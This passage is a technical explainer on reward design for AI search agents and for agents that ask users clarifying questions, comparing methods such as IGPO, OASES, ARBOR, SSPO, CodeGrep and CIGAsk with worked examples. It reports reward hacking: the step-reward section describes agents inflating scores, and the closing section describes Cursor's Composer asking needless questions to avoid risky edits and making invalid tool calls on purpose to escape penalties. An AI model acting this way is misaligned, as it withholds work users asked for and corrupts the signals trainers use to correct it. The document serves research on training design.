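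Trainers should track searches and accuracy separately for easy and hard questions, and lower the charge as soon as accuracy on the hard ones starts to fall. Once the agent has stopped searching altogether, lowering the charge may no longer help.

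## Rewarding each search for what it contributes

Trainers can also score each search separately, so that useful searches earn more than useless ones in the same attempt. In their developers' tests, these rewards raised scores by about two to four points over training on the outcome alone. But in a separate team's comparison, an outcome-only reward performed best in three of five settings, and details of the training setup often mattered more than the choice of reward. Trainers can score a coding agent's searches more directly, because a finished patch shows which files the agent should have found.

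### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose an agent has to find the birthday of the director of the film *The Opposite of Sex*. In one attempt it searches for the director's name and then for that person's date of birth. In another it looks up the cast, the soundtrack and two reviews before it happens on a page with the date. An outcome-only reward gives both attempts a 1. If some other attempts in the group fail, training reinforces every search in these two attempts equally. If all the attempts succeed, the agent learns nothing from the question.

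Groups with identical rewards are common. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents of three sizes on multi-step questions and found that all attempts had the same outcome reward in 41% to 48% of groups. In most of these groups every attempt was right, but about 14% of all groups had only wrong attempts.

A flat penalty for each search would favour the shorter attempt but wouldn't show which searches in the longer one were useless. HiPRAG's bonus depends on whether the model could have supplied a fact without searching, but a fact it couldn't have supplied may still not help answer the question.

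### Scoring the change in the answer

IGPO (Information Gain-based Policy Optimization) scores a search by how much more probable it makes the correct answer. After each search, the training program calculates the probability that the model would give the known answer, based on everything in the attempt so far. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, write the reward for search $t$ as

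$$r_t = \log p_t - \log p_{t-1}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability after that search. *A²TGPO* (2026) instead describes IGPO's reward as the change in the probability itself, adjusted for the length of the answer. The two versions can rank searches differently. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.2 before any search, then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 after three searches:

| Search | Probability of the right answer | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
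| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Total | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.39 |

The first and third searches earn the same if the reward is the change in probability. With the change in log probability as the reward, the first earns about twice as much, because it multiplied the probability by 2.5 and the third by only 1.6. Logarithms also give great weight to changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 would earn 2.3, more than all three searches in the table together, although the agent would still almost certainly answer wrongly.

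The second search scores zero either way, but IGPO then adjusts the scores. It subtracts the average for all the searches in the group and divides by their standard deviation, so a search that changed nothing gets a negative score whenever the average gain is positive. Each search then receives a discounted share of later scores, including the score for the final answer. This gives the second search some credit if it found a name that the third one needed, but a useless second search would get the same share.

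Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, argue that the probability of a known answer is a poor guide to how the model would actually answer halfway through a search. To measure it, trainers often have to add a phrase announcing that there is now enough information, which the agent itself might not have concluded. OASES instead has the model answer the question after every search, using only what it has so far, and scores each of these trial answers in the same way as a final one. If $g_t$ is the score after search $t$, the reward is

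$$r_t = \alpha\,(g_t - g_{t-1})$$

with $\alpha$ usually 0.5. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \alpha\,(g_T - g_0)$$

If the scores in the example were 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the three searches would earn 0.15, 0 and 0.15, for a total of 0.3. An agent can't increase that total by adding pointless searches, or by losing the right answer and finding it again. But the two routes to the director's birthday would also earn the same total, because OASES doesn't penalize detours. An agent may also need a penalty for each search to learn to avoid them.

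Zhang and colleagues show the scores for this question. Before searching, the model guessed April 20, 1962. After one search gave it the director's name, Don Roos, it answered April 14, 1950. The right date is April 14, 1955. The score counts matching words, so the two wrong dates earned 0.33 and 0.67. The search deserved credit, but it got it because the second date happened to share two of its three words with the right one. In another example, a wrong university earned 0.44 before any search because its name shared "of" and "California" with the right one.

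OASES also trains the model on its trial answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with these F1 scores:

| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome reward only | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |
| With step rewards | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 |
| With training on trial answers | 58.8 | 58.6 | 27.6 |
| With both | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |

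Step rewards alone made the agent slightly worse on all three sets. One attempt by a model trained only to search suggests why. The model had found the right answer, that a room in the White House was first used as a reception room. But when asked for a trial answer at that point, it gave a population figure copied from an example in its prompt. All of its searches scored zero, even though its final answer was right.

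With both parts, the gain over the outcome-only version is about two points. OASES scores 58.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA in the main results instead of 59.7, so even differences of this size are uncertain. OASES leads the outcome-only Search-R1 by much more, averaging 50.0 to 42.1 over five sets of questions. Step rewards can't explain most of that lead, because Zhang and colleagues' own outcome-only version was already seven points ahead of Search-R1 on HotpotQA. The trial answers take little compute, since they make up only 15% of the text the model writes during training.

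Other methods use the same kind of gain differently. *CIGPO* (2026) calculates the probability with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure doesn't shift as the agent trains. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to choose which partial attempts to continue during training, and *InfoPO* (2026) rewards the agent for the information it gets by asking users questions.

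### Comparing searches with a reference

A reward can also depend on what a search returned instead of how the model's answer changed. In *StepSearch* (2025), the training questions come with reference searches. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, GPT-4o splits each question into sub-questions and writes queries for them, and the method scores each of the agent's searches against the documents that contain the needed information:

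$$r_t = \text{new coverage}_t - \text{redundancy}_t$$

New coverage is how much more closely the retrieved documents match the reference ones after a search, measured by shared words, with rare words counting more. Redundancy is the penalty for retrieving the same documents again. In the earlier example, the second search would earn a reward if it returned a reference document that the model could not yet use, and would be penalized if it repeated the first search. But a good source that isn't among the references may earn little.

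*StepSearch* reports consistent gains over earlier methods. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the methods under the same settings, StepSearch averaged 42.4, almost the same as Search-R1 and below R1-Searcher's 45.9. Both of those agents are trained only on outcomes.

*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of the facts that connect a question to its answer. The answer is worth 1, a name one link away is worth 1/2, and a name two links away is worth 1/4. The agent earns this amount when a search first returns the name and again when the agent first uses the name in its reasoning. For the question of where the director of *Inception* was born, finding the name Christopher Nolan earns credit even if the agent still can't name the city.

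Distance on the map correlates with success. By the fourth step, correct attempts had come within 0.5 links of the answer on average, compared with 2.6 for incorrect ones. The drawback is that every training question needs its own map, and Liu, Feng and colleagues wrote 1,000 synthetic questions for this purpose.

### Reusable written criteria

ARBOR has a language model judge how well the agent searched. It scores the whole search process of an attempt, not each search separately, but unlike an outcome reward it can distinguish between two attempts with the same answer. It works as follows:

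1. A language model compares the best attempt in a group with the worst one and with the runner-up, and drafts criteria that describe what the better searcher did.
2. The system keeps a draft only if it separates the attempts in that group and tends to favour the more accurate ones.
3. Once enough drafts have accumulated, the language model merges them into general criteria that apply to any question.
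4. For each new group, a judge compares pairs of attempts on two of these criteria. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.
5. The system discards criteria that no longer separate attempts or no longer favour accurate ones.

The reward for attempt $i$ is roughly

$$R_i = F_{1,i} + 0.1\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

where $s_i$ is its average score from the judge and $\bar{s}$ is the group's average. ARBOR also shrinks the adjustment when it is negative.

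The criterion the system used most often was that a query should target one precise attribute of a named thing. The next most common was that the agent should stop searching once it has enough evidence.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the judge's scores cut the share of groups with identical rewards from 41% to 23%. Random errors by the judge would also reduce that share, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the new differences were informative. But the agent's accuracy, as judged by a language model, rose from 56.9% under ordinary group-relative training to 61.1%, and its exact matches rose from 46.9% to 48.9%. The same language model wrote the criteria, applied them and judged the answers, though Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar trend with a different judge.

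Reusing the criteria seems to matter. When the researchers discarded each criterion after one question, accuracy was 1.0 to 2.7 points lower, depending on model size.

### Reducing the blame for good searches in failed attempts

An attempt can fail even though most of its searches were sensible. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, use a second copy of the model to decide which steps in a failed attempt deserve the most blame. Their method, SSPO (Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization), gives this copy a few pieces of evidence that support the right answer, along with the wrong answer that the agent gave. It then compares how probable each step is for the informed copy and for the agent. In a failed attempt with a negative advantage, the method multiplies the penalty on a step by

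$$w = \min\left(\frac{P_{\text{agent}}}{P_{\text{informed}}},\ 1 + \epsilon\right)$$

If the informed copy is twice as likely as the agent to take the step, the penalty halves. If the copy is less likely than the agent to take it, the penalty grows, up to a limit set by $\epsilon$. Successful attempts keep their ordinary advantages.

These probabilities multiply over every token in a step, so small differences compound. If each of 200 tokens is 1% more probable for the informed copy, the step is about seven times as probable, and the penalty falls by 86%. The weight may therefore work more like an on/off switch than a gradual adjustment.

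A simpler method would train the agent to imitate the informed copy, but the copy has little reason to search. On 50 training questions, the model answered 46% correctly in an average of 17.7 turns. With the evidence it answered 82% correctly in 3.5 turns. Wu, Kuang and colleagues tested both approaches on part of BrowseComp after 50 training steps:

| Method | Correct answers | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
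| Outcome reward only | 12.8% | 36.1 |
| Imitate the informed copy | 11.8% | 30.9 |
| Weight each token separately | 11.8% | 35.5 |
| Weight each step (SSPO) | 14.5% | 37.5 |

The agent that imitated the copy searched less, as if it had the evidence too, and did worse. After 100 steps, SSPO averaged 46.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.6% for outcome-only training, with nearly the same number of turns (20.5 and 20.0). SSPO added about 5% overhead to each training step, not counting the work of collecting evidence for some 6,000 questions.

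In steps whose penalties shrank, the agent tended to make one focused query. In steps with larger penalties, it more often sent several broad queries at once, even when those queries contained more words from the evidence. SSPO seems to have improved how the agent searched without greatly changing how often it searched.

### How step rewards can go wrong

An agent may learn to raise its step scores without finding anything useful. IGPO and OASES both include the agent's own reasoning in the record they evaluate. If the agent writes down a lucky guess and then makes a useless search, the guess could raise the score and the search would get the credit. An agent trained with ARBOR might learn to write in a way that the judge scores highly.

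Training the model to assign a higher probability to the known answer at every stage could create a worse problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model could then memorize the answers, and its searches would appear to have found evidence when they had not.

Searches that rule something out may also get too little credit. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers, and the least likely one is right. The first search rules out the most likely answer, and the second rules out the other wrong one. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 1, so a reward based on probability credits both searches. But the agent's trial answer is still wrong after the first search, so OASES gives all the credit to the second, unless the wrong answers share words with the right one.

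Under either method, a check that finds no mistake receives almost no reward if the agent was already nearly certain of its answer, even if checking in such cases catches enough mistakes to be worthwhile. Step rewards, like the measures of waste described earlier, depend on hindsight.

All of these methods also need a known answer during training. Even ARBOR, whose judge looks only at how the agent searched, uses correct answers to decide which criteria to keep. A market survey has no reference answer, so these methods would need some other measure of quality to train an agent on one.

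### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Zhao and colleagues compared an outcome-only reward, following Search-R1, with IGPO and two other methods that give credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares what the agent did in similar situations across different attempts. Tree-GRPO starts new attempts from the middle of old ones and compares the branches. All four used the same 9,000 training questions, the same code and a limit of four search turns. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers over five sets of questions. The native format is the one the model had already learned for writing tool calls, and the simple format uses plain tags.

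| Model and tool-call format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simple | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, simple | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The outcome-only reward scored highest in three of the five settings, including the best result overall, but came last and next to last in the other two. IGPO did nearly as well as the outcome-only reward with Qwen3-8B, but far worse with the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's probabilities are too noisy to show what a search contributed.

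They also conclude that IGPO encourages too much searching. In the native format, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.0 search turns when trained with IGPO and 1.7 with the outcome-only reward. Under IGPO, 40% of the documents it retrieved overlapped with earlier ones. They reason that when an answer is wrong, the rewards for information gain dominate the update, so the agent learns to keep collecting them.

Their own results make this look less general. IGPO searched more than the outcome-only agent in only two of the five settings, and with the base model it made one search per question. In the setting where it averaged 3.0 turns, doubling the batch from 32 to 64 questions reduced the average to 1.5. The overlap is also partly a result of long attempts, since the untrained model had an overlap of 36% when asked to continue from the same points.

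Other choices changed the results as much as the reward did. The table shows their effects on Qwen3-8B with the native format:

| Change | Gain with the outcome-only reward (points) | Gain with IGPO (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore missing documents during training | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Use the native format instead of the simple one | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Use batches of 32 questions instead of 512 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
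| Limit training and testing to 4 search turns instead of 32 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

The documents were missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these studies use. That copy lacked evidence needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, but the outcome-only agent still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once. For 866 of them, some attempts were right and others wrong, so about a tenth of the training set could reward the agent for guessing after a search that could not have found the evidence. When Zhao and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions, training on the old and the repaired collections gave results within about one point of each other.

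GiGPO gained 3.1 points from the repair and Tree-GRPO gained 2.1, while the best and worst algorithms in the same setting differed by 4.9. Zhao and colleagues' claim that the repair mattered more than the choice of algorithm is therefore only partly true.

Differences between single runs also call for caution. The outcome-only agent scored 37.9 when trained and tested with a limit of 16 search turns and 43.2 with a limit of 32. The 16-turn limit was the middle value and scored worst for no obvious reason, which suggests that chance can move a result by several points. The learning rate also varied between algorithms, because some runs would otherwise have collapsed.

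The comparison doesn't include OASES, ARBOR or SSPO, and its questions need few searches. Step rewards may matter more on tasks like BrowseComp, where Wu, Kuang and colleagues' agents took nearly 40 turns and a single outcome is weak evidence about any one turn. For short tasks, though, a trainer would probably do better to check that the search tool can find the answers, then start with an outcome-only reward.

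### Rewarding an agent for finding the right code

Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCOUT*, use developers' patches to train agents that only search. CodeScout receives a bug report and a terminal, then submits a list of files, modules (classes and similar units) and functions that need editing. The reward is the sum of three F1 scores:

$$R = F_1^{\text{files}} + F_1^{\text{modules}} + F_1^{\text{functions}}$$

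This rewards the final list, so individual searches still share the credit. The agent can also read unneeded files without losing reward, as long as it leaves them off the list.

The 14-billion-parameter version often used up its turns without submitting anything, and training collapsed. Sutawika and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus of 1 for finishing in exactly four turns, the maximum. The bonus equals a perfect score for files, so an agent that finds everything in two turns still gains a lot of reward by taking two more. As a result, we can't tell from an agent trained this way how much searching the tasks required.

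Training greatly improved the lists. These are the results for the 14B model on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File precision | 36.5% | 71.0% |
| File recall | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| Function precision | 14.5% | 43.7% |
| Function recall | 23.6% | 40.3% |

After training, the agent submitted far fewer wrong files and was much better at finding the right functions within files, but it didn't find more of the right files. CodeScout's F1 score for files was 69%, still well below the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in the same harness.

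The agent's commands also became less varied. At first it used `grep`, `find`, `wc`, `cat` and others. After about 200 of the 300 training steps, it used almost nothing but `rg`, a fast text search, and `sed`, which can print chosen lines of a file. A 4B version kept a slightly wider set. Using fewer kinds of commands doesn't mean the agents read less, because one `rg` command can search a whole project.

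Sutawika and colleagues then gave CodeScout's lists to agents that fix bugs:

| Agent and list | Tasks solved | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, no list | 13.4% | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeScout's list | 17.2% | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, list from the correct patch | 19.6% | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, no list | 45.2% | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, CodeScout's list | 46.0% | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, list from the correct patch | 52.0% | 46.7 |

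The weaker agent benefited more from CodeScout. Even a perfect list raised the stronger agent's score by only about seven points, so better searching alone could not have fixed most of its failures.

### A separate search agent for a frozen coding agent

In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter search agent to help a coding agent that they left unchanged. The search agent makes up to eight searches or reads at once in each turn, for up to three turns, and then returns a short list of files. The coding agent, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in OpenHands, receives the list in its prompt.

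The target list starts with the files in the patch. To add files that an agent has to read but not change, Chen and colleagues examined 67,074 recorded attempts by other agents. If an agent had opened a file and a language model judged the agent's next reasoning step to be relevant, they added the file to the list. Agents sometimes reason at length about files they don't need, so these labels are estimates, but they are cheaper than the expert annotation behind *ContextBench*.

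The reward gives precision more weight than recall:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If four files are needed, a list with just two of them scores 0.83, while a list with all four plus four wrong ones scores 0.56. Chen and colleagues reason that the coding agent can usually find a missing file itself, but a wrong file distracts it.

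They tried three versions of the reward. The original averaged this score with one for line numbers and reduced the result if the agent made more than four calls per turn. The second removed that reduction and instead shrank the update for attempts with fewer than four calls per turn. The final version also dropped the score for line numbers, which the coding agent didn't use.

| Version | File precision | Search turns | Tasks solved | Coding agent's tokens per solved task |
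| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search agent | – | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| Original reward | 64.1% | 3.8 | 27.0% | 627,000 |
| Adjusted update | 58.9% | 2.9 | 26.6% | 584,000 |
| No line numbers | 67.7% | 2.3 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

The original version also drifted more than three times as far from the starting model as the next one. Chen and colleagues conclude that efficiency signals should go in the update rather than the reward. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that choice, because the rules also targeted different behavior. The original discouraged making many calls per turn, while the later one applied to attempts that made few.

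The coding agent solved 39 of the 500 tasks only with CodeGrep's help and 33 only without it, a gain small enough to be chance. The savings are more convincing, because on the 96 tasks solved both with and without it, CodeGrep cut the average number of turns from 20.1 to 18.3 and tokens by 15%.

One bug in the web framework Django shows where such savings can come from. Without CodeGrep's list, the coding agent searched for "oauth2", a word from the bug report that appears nowhere in Django, and gave up after 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens. With the list, it opened the right file on its sixth action and fixed the bug in 15 actions, using 307,000 tokens.

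A less precise search tool can do harm. BM25, a standard keyword search with a precision of 37.5%, increased tokens per solved task by 21% and slightly lowered the number of tasks solved. Jina, which searches by meaning and had a precision of 44.5%, made little difference to the number solved. Chen and colleagues infer that search results help only above some threshold of precision. Three tools are too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual improvement, and the precision needed probably depends on the coding agent.

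Each training run took about 27 hours on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The agent only reads code, so the researchers could give it plain copies of each project instead of building an environment to run the code. This cut the setup time for each attempt from minutes to milliseconds. A deployed system also has to run a second model for every task, and that model's tokens reduce the 15% saving.

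## Training an agent to ask the user questions

Agents often guess at missing requirements instead of asking. Reinforcement learning can teach them to ask more often and more usefully. In the studies that achieved this, the reward scored the questions, either along with the final result or instead of it. Such rewards can also have unintended effects. Cursor's coding model, for example, learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits.

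### Training without a user

Asking the user a question takes their time and may stop the work until they reply, while reading a file takes a moment of computer time. But the user can supply information that no file contains, such as which of two behaviours they prefer.

Many coding agents train in environments that contain a task description, a copy of the project and hidden tests, but no user. If the agent asks a question, it uses up part of the attempt and gets no answer. If the harness also ends the attempt when a message has no tool call, an agent that stops to ask submits no patch and receives a reward of 0. Training then makes such messages less likely. An agent that guesses will sometimes pass the tests, and training reinforces the guess.

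Adding a user to the training environment is difficult because a person is much harder to simulate than the computer they use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an account of training at Cursor.

Strong models ask too few questions when a task requires them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 coding and database tasks. The agents could not find these details by searching, but they had a tool for asking the user. A language model played the user, supplying a detail if the question targeted it and otherwise replying that the question was irrelevant. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

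| Model and task type | Solved with all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
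| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The number of solved tasks drops so steeply partly because an agent had to recover every missing detail to solve a task. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four details will ask about all four only 14% of the time. But the agents also missed most of the missing details in the coding tasks.

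These results are what one would expect if training discouraged questions, but they don't establish the cause. Trinh and colleagues didn't test versions of these models from before the developers applied reinforcement learning, and those versions may have asked just as few questions.

### When to ask and what to ask

An agent has to decide whether a question is worth asking and, if so, which one. Suppose a user asks for pagination on a long list. The agent assigns a 60% probability to numbered pages and 40% to a list that loads more items as the user scrolls. It will build either version correctly, and a question costs a tenth of the reward. The expected rewards are

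$$\text{guess: } 0.60, \qquad \text{ask: } 1 - 0.10 = 0.90$$

The net value of asking is 0.30, so the agent should ask. If it were more than 90% sure of one reading, it should build that version without asking.

This assumes that the reply reveals which version the user wants. The reply to "Do you want numbered pages or continuous scrolling?" probably will, but "Could you say more about the list?" might only get the user to repeat the request. If the reply has a 50% chance of revealing the right version, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.70, and the net value falls to 0.10. Below a 25% chance, the agent should guess.

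If a design document in the project specifies the layout and reading it lowers the reward by only 0.02, the agent should read the document instead of asking the user. *LHAW* (2026), a study of underspecified long tasks, notes that agents can sometimes recover missing details by exploring, for example by listing the contents of a folder. It leaves the question of how to value a user's time to future work, so the penalty of a tenth of the reward in this example is an assumption.

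*CONTRA* (2026) applies the same reasoning to code. It generates programs based on different answers to a question, then runs them to see whether they behave differently. If they behave the same, the answer wouldn't matter, so the agent has no reason to ask.

A developer can also train separate models to decide when to ask and what to ask. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, trained a small classifier to detect unclear programming requests and a one-billion-parameter model to write the questions. They used synthetic examples and no reinforcement learning. Undergraduate research assistants compared 100 pairs of questions and preferred the trained model's to the original model's for precision and focus in 68% of them.

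A classifier that reads only the conversation will miss gaps that appear once work begins. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for exploring the database, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%, because the agent had to look around before it could tell what to ask.

An evaluation needs both vague and complete instructions to show whether an agent asks at the right times, not just how often it asks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask about vague instructions at similar rates can differ substantially in how accurately they tell the two apart.

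### Rewarding questions that find a gap

Because Trinh and colleagues knew which details were missing, they could reward questions directly. They trained Qwen3-32B on 120 tasks of each type. The agent gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a missing detail and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of missing details it had found.

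On 30 held-out tasks of each type, the trained agent asked about more of the missing details, asked a larger share of relevant questions, and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa.

This reward encourages speculative questions. Under the per-question score alone, a question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a missing detail. If a task has four missing details, the final score lowers that threshold to about 15%. Every task in the benchmark has missing details, so the results don't show whether the trained agent would bother users with questions about a complete request.

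### *Asking What Matters*

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) focuses on what to ask. It defines a useful question as one that is relevant to the task, meaning that the information it seeks affects whether the agent succeeds, and answerable by the person who reported the bug.

To measure relevance, they sorted missing information into six categories and rewrote issues from SWE-bench Verified with some categories left out. A coding agent's success rate was 23.7% on 700 of these rewrites and 43.8% on the full issues. They then estimated how strongly each category was associated with success using Shapley values, which divide credit among several factors. Error information, such as a stack trace, had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098) and expected behaviour (0.057). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

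Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the most important information is not what reporters most often omit, but their figures conflict on this point. Their table shows error information missing from 65% of very vague issues and expected behaviour missing from 33%, while their text reverses the two numbers. If the table is right, error information is both the most important category and the one most often missing.

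A question counts as answerable if the full issue contains the answer and the shortened one does not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something concrete that a user could see or do. A user can share a stack trace, for example, but probably doesn't know the order in which a program's internal components run.

The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. It first learned from 3,000 examples and then went through group-relative training on 1,000 issues. A language model scored each set of questions in four stages:

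1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity:** the share that aren't generic or similar to one another.
3. **Answerability:** the share that the full issue answers.
4. **Relevance:** the average importance of the categories the questions ask about.

The reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that fails a stage's threshold gets no reward, so the model can't make up for redundant questions with high scores in later stages. No coding agent runs during this training, because a full attempt to fix the bug for every set would take too much compute.

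The reward has no per-question penalty, but it averages scores across questions, which discourages weak ones. When two questions are both answerable, adding an unanswerable third lowers the answerability score from 1 to 0.67 and the reward by 0.08, if the other scores stay the same.

In the final test, each model asked its questions once, before the coding agent started work. GPT-5, with access to the full issue, played the user. The table gives the results on 250 shortened issues:

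| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three issues, which could easily be chance. Its gain in efficiency is clearer, since it matched GPT-5's performance with 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26.4% were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. On a bug that added unwanted spaces to PDF files, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem, and software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system's internal spacing, which most users couldn't answer.

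Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that CLARITI reached 88% of the success rate with full issues, while the agent reached 54% of that rate without asking questions. Missing information lowered the success rate by 19.2 points, and CLARITI recovered 14.4 of them, or 75%. Most of its questions were still unanswerable or redundant, so a real user would have found many of them frustrating.

Without reinforcement learning, the model asked 1.5 questions per task and the agent solved 24.2% of tasks. The agent solved 32.0% when the reward left out relevance and 24.4% when it left out answerability. The researchers conclude from the last figure that unanswerable questions harm the agent. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. The questions from the version trained without the answerability reward were answerable 34.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 nano's, yet the agent solved 29.6%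 of tasks with GPT-5 nano's questions. Something else about the questions, or random variation in training, probably contributed to the drop.

### CIGAsk

CIGAsk trains one model to decide both when to ask the user a question and what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tests it mainly on questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019, so the model should ask which year the user means. GPT-4o plays the user, with access to the intended question.

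To score what the model asks, CIGAsk measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P(y^* \mid h)$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $u$ is the reply and $h$ is everything before the reply, including the question. A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities. The reward for the question is 0.3 times the gain, within limits. If the reply raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the gain is 0.69 and the reward is 0.21. A lucky guess written before the reply does not raise this reward, because it appears in both calculations, but it can distort information-gain rewards for searches.

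To teach the model when to ask, CIGAsk adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking a question instead of answering directly raises this part of the reward by 0.6 when the request is ambiguous and lowers it by 0.3 when the request is clear. Considering only this part, a model that can't tell whether a request is ambiguous should ask whenever the probability of ambiguity is above one third.

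Li, Wu and Meng trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without each part. The F1 scores are for the final answers:

| Reward | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome, gain and bonus (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Outcome and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Outcome and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking, while the gain reward makes the questions more useful. Without the bonus, the model also more often failed to ask a proper question, and sometimes it wrote the user's reply itself.

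Outcome-only training did not teach the model to ask much, even though a simulated user was there to answer. This is not evidence that such training suppresses questions, because the fine-tuned model from which all four versions started never asked any in the same test. When a model rarely asks during training, the reward has few questions to reinforce.

CIGAsk asks too often to be called fully selective. About 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, the request is already clear roughly three-fifths of the times the model asks. It asked less often on two sets of ordinary trivia and search questions, at 5.6% and 9.4% of the time. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

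The method needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training request. A coding task has many correct patches, so the probability of one reference patch would be a poor measure of how much the user's reply helped.

### Questions that postpone work

Cursor trains its Composer model partly on the reactions of real users, so it doesn't need to simulate them. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate of edits, but their post doesn't describe the new rule.

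Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a response with no edit, such as a question, earns 0. If a difficult edit has a 40% chance of being kept, making it has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Asking a question therefore has the higher expected reward, even if the request is perfectly clear and the reply can't improve the edit.

Composer similarly learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

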